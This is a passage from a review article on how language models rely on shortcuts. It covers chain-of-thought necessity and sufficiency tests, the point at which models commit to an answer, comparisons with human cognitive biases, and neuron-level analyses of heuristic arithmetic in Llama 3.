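*Necessity* is the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer. *Sufficiency* is the share of sentences that lead to the original answer when the model sees only that sentence and the question. Suppose that two of six deletions change the answer and one sentence is enough by itself. The combined score is

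necessity × (1 − sufficiency) = 2/6 × 5/6 ≈ 0.28

A score near zero means, on their reading, that the answer was fixed whatever the model wrote. These are some of the results for judging whether film reviews are positive and for solving school mathematics problems:

| Model | Reviews, necessity | Reviews, sufficiency | Mathematics, necessity | Mathematics, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
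| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| Grok-4, reasoning | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

The other tasks cover news topics, medicine, common sense and science. Claude Opus 4.6 had a necessity between 2% and 6% on all four. OpenAI's o4-mini scored at least 74% on every task except medicine, where it scored 24%.

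Basu and Chakraborty also compared accuracy with and without written reasoning, and sorted the results into three modes. In *genuine reasoning*, the written reasoning raises accuracy and individual steps matter. In *scaffolding*, it raises accuracy but no individual step matters. In *decoration*, it doesn't raise accuracy and no individual step matters. They conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, as used for o4-mini, makes a model depend on its reasoning steps.

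The o4-mini figures look like a measurement error. A film review has only two possible labels, so a model that guessed at random would match its earlier answer about half the time. Given the review and one sentence of its own reasoning, o4-mini matched its earlier answer 1.6% of the time. Shuffling the sentences changed its answer 91% of the time. A likely explanation is that many replies were empty or unreadable to the scoring program, which would raise the necessity score and lower the sufficiency score.

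The researchers had already encountered a problem of this kind. Correcting the program that read the news-topic answers raised Claude Opus's accuracy from 27% to 86% and cut its necessity from 73% to 3.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro still has 36% accuracy and 76% necessity on that task, which resembles Claude's result before the correction, though the researchers attribute Gemini's result to wrong conclusions by the model. Their main example of scaffolding is Kimi K2.5, whose mathematics score rose from 2% to 96% when it wrote its reasoning. But in a further test without reasoning, it scored 0% on the film reviews, again far below guessing.

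### Does an unchanged answer mean that the step was idle?

The low necessity scores are easier to believe but hard to interpret. Suppose a review complains about the acting and the plot, and the model writes a sentence about each. If we delete either sentence, the other still supports "negative", so each sentence's necessity is zero even if the model used both. We would have to delete both to see whether the answer depended on them, and even then the model could reread the review, which stays visible throughout.

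Basu and Chakraborty considered this objection and tried to rule it out. If a model has k separate lines of reasoning, each enough for the answer, they argue that one deletion can disrupt at most a share 1/k of them. That gives

necessity ≤ 1/k, and therefore k ≤ 1/necessity

For GPT-5.4 on film reviews, the formula gives a maximum of 1/0.001 = 1,000. k = 2 satisfies it, because with two sufficient lines, deleting any one line is harmless. They instead take the limit to mean that the model would need at least 1,000 lines of reasoning, which would be absurd.

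Later steps can also repeat what earlier ones established. If we delete "5 + 2 = 7" from a calculation, the next line, "7 + 2 = 9", still contains the 7. The chain may also state the final answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, studied this problem by corrupting steps instead of deleting them. When a chain ended with a line stating the answer, corrupting its final third lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 points. With that line removed, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so the larger drop mostly reflected where the answer was written.

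Garcia also gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer line. Several models with 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line almost every time, while Qwen 2.5-32B did so in about 1% of cases. Copying the last line therefore may not explain the deletion results for large models, but ruling it out would require removing that line from the test.

Basu and Chakraborty propose a remedy in which, during training, a program deletes a random reasoning step and rewards the model if its answer changes. They tried this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 200 mathematics problems, and report an average reward of −0.14, or −0.13 with an added safeguard, against −0.34 for training on correctness alone. But they didn't measure necessity after training, so we don't know whether the model came to depend more on its steps. The reward could also favour a fragile model that gives a wrong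 answer whenever any text is missing.

The safeguard is meant to keep the model's dependence on its steps from falling too low. It measures that dependence with a divergence, which is how much the answer probabilities change when a step is missing. The minimum was −0.05, but a divergence can't be negative, so the safeguard could never have taken effect. The measured value stayed at 0.0000035, which suggests that deleting a step still made almost no difference.

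### Cues at the start of a chain

A shortcut can also steer the reasoning itself. In *First Heuristic Then Rational*, Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024) tested this with problems like this one. Peggy has 5 apples, Walter has 2 more than Peggy, Judy's mother has 3 fewer than Peggy, and Judy has 2 more than Walter. How many does Judy have? The shortest solution goes from Peggy (5) to Walter (7) to Judy (9). The number of apples Judy's mother has is irrelevant, but a model that relies on shared words may calculate it because "Judy" also appears in the question.

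GPT-4 was given ordinary school problems with one irrelevant sentence added. It used that sentence 21% of the time when the sentence had no special link to the question, and 36% of the time when the sentence and the question shared a name. For PaLM 2, an earlier Google model, the figures were 18% and 58%.

The researchers then wrote five-step problems with a distractor, a tempting but unhelpful fact, at each step. They supplied the correct steps up to some point and recorded whether the model chose the useful fact or the distractor next. Models chose the distractor more often when the answer was still several steps away. The trend was clearest for PaLM 2 and GPT-4.

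Aoki and colleagues infer that models can look only a few steps ahead and rely on cues until they are close to the goal. But a model close to the goal also has more correct steps already in its context, and this alone could help it choose the next step correctly. The four models tested date from 2024 or earlier and had no training in long reasoning, so the trend may not hold for current models.

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when a reasoning model's first step was wrong, its final answer was usually wrong too. Hard questions would produce both errors, so the correlation doesn't show that the first step caused the wrong answer.

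### When does a model settle on its answer?

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with deleting steps by stopping the reasoning partway, making the model answer, and comparing that answer with the one it gives after the full chain. If the answers match even when the reasoning is stopped near the start, the rest of the chain probably had little effect.

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning chains from five open models at every tenth of their length. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy ranged from 31% to 42% with no reasoning and from 49% to 73% with the full chain. Accuracy rose most steeply after the first 60% of the chain.

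The researchers also tested whether extra text alone helped. Random text of the same length changed accuracy by at most about 4 points, and reasoning copied from another question helped little or did harm. Reasoning for the right question, with its words shuffled, raised accuracy by at most 11 points, compared with 18 to 33 for the original. These models therefore needed the content of the reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, though, 7% to 11% of questions went from a right answer to a wrong one with reasoning.

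In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), Scalena, Candussio and colleagues looked for the sentence at which a model's confidence rises most, which they call the *commitment boundary*. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. After that point, the models kept questioning and rechecking their answers, but the final answer hardly ever changed.

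GPT-OSS-20B's answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when a fifth of the numbers before the boundary were corrupted, and in 95% when a fifth of those after it were. The comparison favours the second case because the model still had the whole correct derivation in its context. Scalena and colleagues also kept only chains that had improved the answer, so their figures can't be used to estimate how often reasoning is useless from the start.

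Whether written reasoning replaces the shortcut seems to depend heavily on the difficulty of the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from part of a reasoning chain: forcing an early answer, training a probe on the activations, and having another model read the text. On questions that mostly require recall, the first two methods could predict the answer almost at once, long before the text revealed it. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, DeepSeek-R1's text and internal answer developed together, while a smaller gap remained for GPT-OSS-120B.

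Stopping the reasoning early cut the text by 80% on recall questions and 30% on hard ones, with similar accuracy. Reaching the final answer early is a problem only when that answer is wrong and the model got it from a cue.

Few wrong answers seem to be decided from the start. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) puts the share at 1% to 3% for ordinary models and 12.4% for a reasoning model. But a strong cue can settle the answer early. In the same study, a model gave a particular answer 37% of the time without a suggestion and 95% of the time when the prompt suggested it. With the suggestion, most of the model's written steps no longer affected the outcome.

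Incorrect written reasoning can change an answer that the model would have reached without any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that removing the written reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Supplying incorrect reasoning changed answers more often, including more than half of them for every model on one task.

### When longer reasoning corrects the first answer

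Written reasoning has had mixed effects on wrong defaults. It made Qwen3-32B much less likely to keep an overturned answer in the study by Sadhu and colleagues, but it made the model worse at ReasoningTrap's altered puzzles.

Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, tested this more generally. They asked two Qwen models for an immediate answer, then asked the same questions again with full reasoning:

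| Test | Qwen3-8B, wrong at first | Same wrong answer after reasoning | Qwen3-Next-80B, wrong at first | Same wrong answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 52% | 26% | 41% | 32% |
| DetectBench (finding clues) | 44% | 36% | 39% | 35% |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 42% | 62% | 38% | 59% |

The second figure for each model is a share of its wrong first answers. On the first two tests, reasoning changed about two thirds or more of those answers, though some changed to another wrong answer. MuSR has fewer options per question than MMLU-Pro, so a model is more likely to choose the same wrong one twice. These tests also don't show which first answers came from a surface cue.

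*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) addresses that question more directly. Models had to predict the results of real policies, and some of those results were counter-intuitive. In one well-known experiment, a daycare centre began to fine parents for collecting their children late, and more parents came late. Models got this case right only 39% of the time.

In this paper's results, written reasoning weakened the shortcut but did not fully replace it. Reasoning multiplied the odds of a right answer by 17.3 in ordinary cases but by only 4.8 in counter-intuitive ones, a benefit 45% smaller in log-odds. For a model that would otherwise be right half the time, reasoning would raise accuracy to about 95% in ordinary cases and 83% in counter-intuitive ones. The paper suggests that the reasoning often starts from the same intuition that produces the error.

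Rechecking helps most when the problem contains something the model can check. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) prompted models to reconsider and answer again. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, and about twice as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Accuracy on crossword clues rose by less than half a percentage point.

On their own, models usually keep the answer or belief they already have. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that over 90% of rechecks in reasoning models' chains left the answer unchanged. Many of those answers were right, so this is not a failure rate. *TuringSpace* (2026) traced failures on interactive puzzles to a wrong belief formed in the first few steps. Models switched to the correct belief in only 6.5% of attempts, almost always after the screen showed that the puzzle was already lost.

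Having a second model take over the reasoning has similar limits. Ballon and colleagues gave a stronger model the unfinished, mistaken reasoning of a weaker one. The stronger model often recovered if it could continue reasoning, but often repeated the weaker model's error if it had to answer immediately.

Models are also bad at judging whether further reasoning has improved an answer. Shen and Yao took cases in which Qwen3-8B changed its answer partway through its reasoning and asked it to choose between the earlier and later answers. It chose the later one more than 95% of the time. When the earlier answer was correct, it chose that answer 6.7% of the time on MMLU-Pro and never on MuSR.

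They therefore sent such questions to three other models, which saw neither answer, and took a vote. For Qwen3-4B, this raised accuracy from 59% to 66% on a test that requires combining several facts. Some of the gain may come from asking stronger models, since the three included DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

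## How far does the comparison with human cognitive biases hold?

People also give quick wrong answers that they could correct by thinking longer, so a model's shortcuts look a lot like human cognitive biases. Models make some of the same errors as people, but there is much less evidence that the causes are the same. Models also make errors that people rarely make.

### Heuristics and two kinds of thinking

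In the early 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people judge probabilities and quantities with a few simple heuristics, which usually work but sometimes cause systematic errors. With one of these, the *availability heuristic*, people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. This fails when the examples are memorable for some other reason, such as press coverage.

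*Dual-process theory* explains many of these errors by distinguishing two kinds of thinking. System 1 is fast and automatic, while System 2 is slow, deliberate and effortful. System 1 produces an initial answer, which stands unless System 2 checks and corrects it.

The Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005, consists of short problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, then

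x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents. The phrase "more than" and the two round numbers act as a surface cue for subtraction.

Some psychologists doubt that there are two distinct systems of thinking, because speed, effort and conscious control don't reliably go together. It's also impossible to tell from a wrong answer alone which kind of thinking produced it. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) point out in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* that a person can reach a tempting wrong answer by careful but mistaken reasoning, and that someone with a well-trained intuition can see the right answer at once.

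### When practice hides an easier method

The *Einstellung effect*, or *mental set*, is the tendency to keep using a practised method when a better one is available. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with problems about measuring water. Suppose three jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the goal is to measure out 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off the first jar's amount once and the third jar's amount twice:

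127 − 21 − 2 × 3 = 100

After practising one method on several measuring problems, people get jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and have to measure out 20. The practised method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does 23 − 3. Many people with this practice miss the easier solution. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a goal of 25, the practised method gives 42, so people have to find 28 − 3.

The practised method counts as a shortcut only in the last problem, where it fails. It is also the longer of the two methods, so people who persist with it don't save effort on the calculation, though they may save the effort of looking for another method. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) attributes the effect partly to memory, since familiar strategies are easier to recall. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) similarly argues that experts who miss unfamiliar solutions try hard enough, but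 their knowledge directs their attention to what they already know.

### The reflection test on language models

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave GPT-3 twelve classic psychology problems, including three from the Cognitive Reflection Test. GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer to all three. Overall, it answered six of the twelve problems correctly and made a typical human error on the other six.

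Small changes to the problems produced errors that people would be unlikely to make. When told that the bat costs $1.00 more than the bat, GPT-3 still answered 10 cents for the ball. In another problem, 15% of a city's cabs were blue and 85% were green. When asked how likely it was that a cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%. These replies suggest that GPT-3 had partly learned the familiar problems themselves, which it could have seen in its training data.

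Hagendorff and colleagues reduced this problem by writing 150 new reflection problems, and they gave the same problems to 455 people. The results for four of the ten OpenAI models they tested were:

| Respondent | Right | Tempting wrong answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3 Davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
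| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

The weakest models rarely made the human error because they often could not interpret the problems. Davinci-003 interpreted them well enough to make the error, and did so more often than people. The error almost disappeared in the later ChatGPT models.

Written reasoning explains only part of the improvement. When told to give the shortest answer possible without explanation, ChatGPT-4 was still right 88% of the time. Practice may explain more of the improvement. Davinci-003 got none of the bat-and-ball problems right without examples, but got 78% right after reading 30 solved ones. OpenAI may have trained the later models on enough similar problems for the right answer to become their default.

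Practice on similar problems is less likely to explain the results on *semantic illusions*, which are questions with a false assumption, because these questions vary much more than the sums. One asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, though Noah built it. ChatGPT-4 handled 88% of the questions correctly, while 64% of people's answers missed the error.

### Altering the principle of the problem

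If practice made the right answer a default, models should struggle with a similar problem that has a different solution. Ma, Xie and colleagues tested this in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) with five models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5. They changed the mathematics of the reflection problems while keeping the wording as similar as possible, and asked the models to think step by step.

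| Change to the problem | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, altered | Errors that reuse the old method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two prices become two distances with a shared stretch | 99.1% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| People who make things together now walk together | 73.3% | 27.5% | 52.8% |
| Daily doubling becomes a constant daily increase | 86.8% | 12.5% | 51.4% |

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, averaged 10.0% on the altered problems. It could apply the familiar method to new numbers, which the other models had difficulty doing, but it still used that method when the principle had changed.

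Ma and colleagues compare the models' errors to human System 1 thinking, but the doubling problems don't fit that comparison well. In one of the original problems, infections in a city double every day and the whole city is infected after six days. Half the city is infected after five days, but people are tempted to say three. In the altered version, infections rise by the same number each day, so three is roughly right. A model with the human intuition would therefore do better on the altered version, as the people in the study did. Instead, the models often gave the answer to the original problem. They seem to have had a default answer for this famous type of puzzle that was the opposite of the human one.

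The human comparison used only five people, all colleagues from the researchers' laboratory, and each answered a fifth of the problems. Their accuracy was only 14% lower with the shared distances than with the original prices. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

### Believable conclusions

People and models match most closely in their *content effects*, which are differences in how well they reason about the same logical structure depending on its subject. For example, someone might argue that all students read, some people who read also write essays, and therefore some students write essays. The conclusion is believable, but it doesn't follow, because the readers who write essays might not be students. Replacing "write essays" with "are professors" keeps the same structure but makes people much less likely to accept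 the argument.

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave newly written problems of this kind to people and five models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Google's PaLM 2. Both people and models tended to accept an argument if its conclusion was believable, whether or not the argument was valid. All of them were more accurate when belief and logic agreed.

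The researchers also used Wason's selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, you must turn over D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 3 could. People often choose 3 instead of 7. They do better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". Realistic rules also helped all five models, three clearly and two marginally.

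On easy comparisons, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, content did not significantly affect the accuracy of people or models. The arguments that people found harder also tended to be harder for the models, even among arguments of the same type. This is better evidence of a shared pattern than similar average scores, which could arise in many ways.

### Errors that people don't make

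On other classic tasks, language models' errors match human ones less closely. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, gave seven models 12 problems, ten times each, and recorded whether each wrong answer was the typical human one. For GPT-3.5, 22% of all replies matched the typical human error and 44% were other errors. For GPT-4, the figures were 4% and 15%. Many of the other errors involved faulty logic or arithmetic. The same model also often gave different answers to the same problem, which makes it harder to claim that the model has a particular bias.

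Results on *anchoring*, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, are also inconsistent. Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, found no anchoring in GPT-3. They asked it to complete code by filling in the length of a string of 40 to 60 characters. An earlier line set a variable to a small or a large number. The average estimate was 41.5 after small numbers and 41.3 after large ones. In two variations where the earlier lines gave the lengths of other strings, larger numbers led to lower estimates, the reverse of anchoring.

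This is limited evidence against anchoring in general. An unrelated variable in a program gives no reason to revise an estimate, whereas experimenters usually ask people to compare the quantity with the anchor before estimating it. But the result shows that a bias found with one task may not appear in another.

### Red herrings and mental sets

Some experiments try to reproduce fixation directly. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023) uses puzzles from *Only Connect*, a British quiz show in which contestants sort 16 words into four groups of four. The puzzles contain deliberate red herrings. In one, "Churchill", "Marx" and "Castro" suggest a group of political figures, but "Castro" belongs with "Canal Street", "Chelsea" and "Darlinghurst", which are all gay districts.

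Human contestants solved 285 of the 494 test puzzles. GPT-4 solved at most seven, regardless of how many solved examples the prompt contained. When the researchers swapped groups between puzzles, which broke up most of the deliberate red herrings, GPT-4 solved up to 68. On a set with no red herrings, it solved up to 471.

The improvement to 68 suggests that red herrings mislead the model, but they can't explain most of its failures, since it still failed on 86% of the swapped puzzles. The set without red herrings was also easier in other ways, because it used synonyms and simple categories instead of British trivia. The models also had to answer without working through the puzzle in writing. The red herrings are misleading words in the puzzle itself, so the experiment doesn't test whether practising a method blinds a model to a better one.

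*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) came closer to Luchins's design. It tested three models on sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, which can be solved by just adding 5 and 9, and sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, which need a longer calculation. A mental set would make the models miss the easy method after practice on the longer sums. But earlier problems usually raised accuracy or left it unchanged, and they didn't change the number of steps the models took.

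The paper nevertheless concludes that the models formed a mental set because they took more steps when asked to reason in writing, but they may simply have been following the request. Each condition had only six sums, and the printed answer key is wrong for three of the twelve. For example, it gives 15 as the answer to 9 + 7 + 6 = ? + 6, but the answer is 16. A model that solved every sum correctly would score 67% on the easy sums and 83% on the longer ones. Those were the highest scores any model achieved, so the best results may have been perfect. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence that models form mental sets from practice within a prompt.

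### Many biases in newer models

Malberg and colleagues built a benchmark to measure 30 biases at once, in 200 scenarios about management decisions, and reported biases in the human direction across 20 models. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, used part of this benchmark to test seven newer model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each item has one version with a biasing feature and one without it. The score is

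s = k × (average answer with the feature − average answer without it) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of points on the answer scale and k is +1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the human direction. If an anchor raises the average answer from 5.0 to 6.6 on an 11-point scale, the score is 1.6/10 = 0.16.

| Bias | What it means in people | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An irrelevant number pulls estimates towards it | +0.16 |
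| Framing | Equivalent descriptions lead to different choices | −0.34 |
| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than equal gains | −0.59 |
| Confirmation | People favour evidence for what they believe | −0.14 |
| Escalation of commitment | People persist because they have already invested | −0.07 |
| Availability | What comes to mind easily seems more common | −0.04 |

Only anchoring clearly shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's. Framing reliably shifted the models' choices in the opposite direction. The other negative scores are uncertain because each bias had only five items.

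Kraishan suggests that fine-tuning may have overcorrected the human biases, but a scoring error is another possible explanation. The benchmark reverses the answer scale in some items, and mishandling those items could make every model appear to have the opposite bias. Malberg and colleagues found biases in the human direction with items from the same pool, which makes it more important to rule out a scoring error.

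The reasoning models were no less biased than their counterparts without reasoning, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. This is a narrow test, because GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 tokens of reasoning whether its limit was 1,024 or 8,192. Telling the models to repeat every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five items, but the average reduction was only 0.015 and not statistically significant.

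Other recent results are also mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites one study in which larger models and reasoning models were less prone to anchoring, and another in which anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models despite written reasoning and instructions to ignore the anchor. It also cites a result on the *conjunction fallacy*, such as judging "a bank teller and a feminist" more probable than "a bank teller". GPT-5 made this error in 18.8% of judgments and people in 58.5%.

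*Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models showed availability effects when judging word frequencies, unlike in Kraishan's management scenarios. But on Wason's task they were more accurate than the human control group, except for ChatGPT in Russian. A current model can therefore have one human bias and lack another, and the result may change with the task or the language.

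### Do similar errors have similar causes?

Repetition is the best-supported similarity. People who practise one method come to rely on it, and training strengthens a cue that keeps predicting the right answer. In both cases, the familiar response can prevail before a better method has any effect. But a few practice problems were enough to mislead people in Luchins's experiment, while a fine-tuned BERT needed more than a thousand examples before the HANS shortcuts appeared in its activations. Examples in a prompt are closer to Luchins's practice problems, but they mostly helped in the experiments by Haq and colleagues.

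The comparison is weaker for effort. People sometimes accept the first answer because checking it is tiring, and Lampinen and colleagues found that people who spent longer on Wason's task did better. A standard language model has no such trade-off within a single forward pass, which produces one token. For a given length of text, the pass takes about the same amount of computation whether the question is easy or hard. Shaki and colleagues note that a model's response time therefore can't show how difficult it found a question, so they measured its confidence instead.

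Some models vary how much computation they use. *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026) describes a small model that repeats part of its processing until a learned mechanism stops it. The model used an average of 8.4 steps for the bat-and-ball problem and 2.8 to complete "The capital of France is". Reasoning models vary how much they write and can leave most of the available computation unused. In Kraishan's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 620 of the 8,192 tokens available. Training may favour short answers, but that is different from a person feeling that further thought isn't worth the effort.

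Models may also copy human biases from text without having the process that causes them in people. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* lists training text and human annotation among the ways human biases can enter a model. Itzhak and colleagues' finding that biases depend mainly on pretraining fits this account but doesn't prove it. In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 rated careful thought above intuition, and their ratings differed from people's by about half a point on an 11-point scale. The paper attributes this to the models' training text. A model could give these ratings without reasoning carefully itself.

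Copying is a less convincing explanation for some effects. People take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together. Shaki and colleagues found that GPT-3 was similarly less confident when the numbers were close. They argue that GPT-3 is unlikely to have copied this from text, because comparisons between neighbouring numbers are probably more common online, which should make the model more confident about them. They suggest that it may have developed something like a mental number line, but the pattern reversed when GPT-3 compared months, so this explanation is uncertain too. Similar behaviour alone can't show whether a model copied a bias or developed it independently.

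### When is a heuristic an error?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects to calling a heuristic irrational just because it breaks a rule of logic or probability. He judges a heuristic by how well it fits the environment in which people use it, which he calls *ecological rationality*. A simple rule can be more accurate than a complex one, because a rule that uses every available detail may fit chance patterns in a small sample. Experimenters often choose problems where a good rule fails. Some classic biases also depend on the design of the experiment. Lampinen and colleagues cite studies in which people gave too little weight to background frequencies, and others in which people gave them too much.

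Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi included versions of three problems that other researchers had made easier for people, drawing mainly on Gigerenzer's work. The results for models were mixed. With the easier version of a question about interpreting an AIDS test, Claude 2's correct answers rose from three in ten to ten, and GPT-4's from five to seven. On Wason's task, GPT-4's score fell from nine to six with the easier version, and Claude 2's from six to four. Ten tries at one problem can't establish a general difference, but changes that help people evidently don't always help models.

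Applied to models, Gigerenzer's view implies that whether a rule is an error depends on the cases it is used on. Word overlap, for example, predicts entailment well in MNLI but poorly in HANS. Researchers therefore need to know which inputs a model will receive in use before they can say how harmful the rule is.

Even if a shortcut usually works, it is hard to defend when the question contains the information needed for a better answer. Someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash, for example, has already given the reason to drive. A person might defend a quick answer because it saved effort, but this hardly applies to a forward pass, which takes the same computation whether or not the model uses a shortcut. A model's heuristics are also adapted to its training data, which can differ from the situations its users face, so a rule that fits the text well can still lead to bad advice.

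The purpose of the answer matters too. Someone who answers "two" to the question about Moses may be overlooking a slip, as people often do in conversation. Hagendorff and colleagues ask whether models should do the same or correct the mistake. Overlooking it may be harmless in casual conversation, but it would leave a user who relies on the model for facts with a false belief.

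## Which parts of the network carry a shortcut?

Researchers have traced simple rules to particular neurons and attention heads, and the results differ between models. In Llama 3, arithmetic depends on thousands of neurons that each contribute a little to the answer. In BERT, some of the heads that match repeated words also support the model's correct answers. In GPT-2, three heads carry much of the effect that an actor's name has on how the model classifies a film review. Switching heads off removed most of the errors in GPT-2 but caused new ones in BERT, so knowing which components carry a shortcut isn't enough to know whether we can safely remove them.

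### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing any steps. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3 70B and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. None of the models had extra training in arithmetic. Llama 3 represents every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it must produce the whole answer in one prediction.

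To find the relevant components, the researchers used *activation patching*. They ran the model on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved its activations. They then ran "226 − 68 =" again, replaced the activation of one component with the saved one, and recorded how the probabilities of the two answers changed. If r is the original answer, r′ the answer to the other problem, P a probability before the replacement and P* the same probability after it, the component's effect is

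E = ½ × [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ]

Suppose the replacement raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers that of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6. The effect is then ½ × (2 + 0.5) = 1.25. A component that plays no part in the calculation scores about zero.

Few attention heads mattered. Three general heads copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the last position in the prompt, where MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. A probe could read the right answer reliably only at that position, and only from layer 16 onwards.

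The researchers then patched single neurons in those layers. For each operator, the 200 most important neurons per layer were enough to preserve most of the model's preference for the right answer. That is about 1.5% of the neurons in each of 16 layers, or 3,200 in total.

They next plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers from 0 to 300. Many of the plots showed a simple pattern, as in these examples:

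| Neuron | Operation | When it is active | Numbers it promotes most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 31, no. 9208 | Addition | The result is roughly between 240 and 300 | 254, 255, 253 |
| Layer 31, no. 2919 | Addition | The tens digit of the result is 6 | 164, 163, 464 |
| Layer 29, no. 1647 | Subtraction | The result is divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288 |
| Layer 30, no. 8806 | Subtraction | The two numbers are equal | 0, 000, 006 |
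| Layer 16, no. 10226 | Addition | One of the numbers is small | 922, 169, 322 |

The first four neurons directly raise the scores of plausible answers. The last responds to the size of a single number, and the numbers it promotes have no obvious connection with the result. Neurons like this one probably provide information that later layers use.

A program assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. It matched a neuron to a rule if the rule covered at least 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most. The researchers set this threshold by checking matches by hand, and they wrote the list of possible rules themselves, so the labels partly reflect the patterns they expected to find.

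### How weak rules add up to one answer

A neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, as in 226 − 68 = 158, and it slightly raises the score of numbers in that range. The rough sizes of the two numbers being subtracted are nearly enough to determine whether the result is in the range, so the model doesn't need the exact answer. But the neuron can't distinguish 158 from the other 30 numbers in the range.

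Suppose that two more rules apply, one for results that end in 8 and one for results whose tens digit is 5. Nikankin and colleagues found rules of this type, but these two and the scores below are only an illustration. Each rule adds 1 to the score of every number that fits it:

| Number | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Tens digit is 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
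| 153 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the numbers from 0 to 999, only 158 fits all three rules. Another 20 numbers fit two rules and 188 fit one. If nothing else affected the scores, 158 would be the most likely answer, but with a probability of only 1.4%. With ten neurons for each rule instead of one, the gap between its score and the next-highest score would grow from 1 to 10, and its probability would rise to 99.9%.

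If we removed the range rule from this example, 158 would tie with 58, 258 and seven other numbers. In the real model, switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums that fit the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other sums fell less. Most answers were still correct because real sums involve more than three rules, and because some neurons don't respond to every sum that fits their rule.

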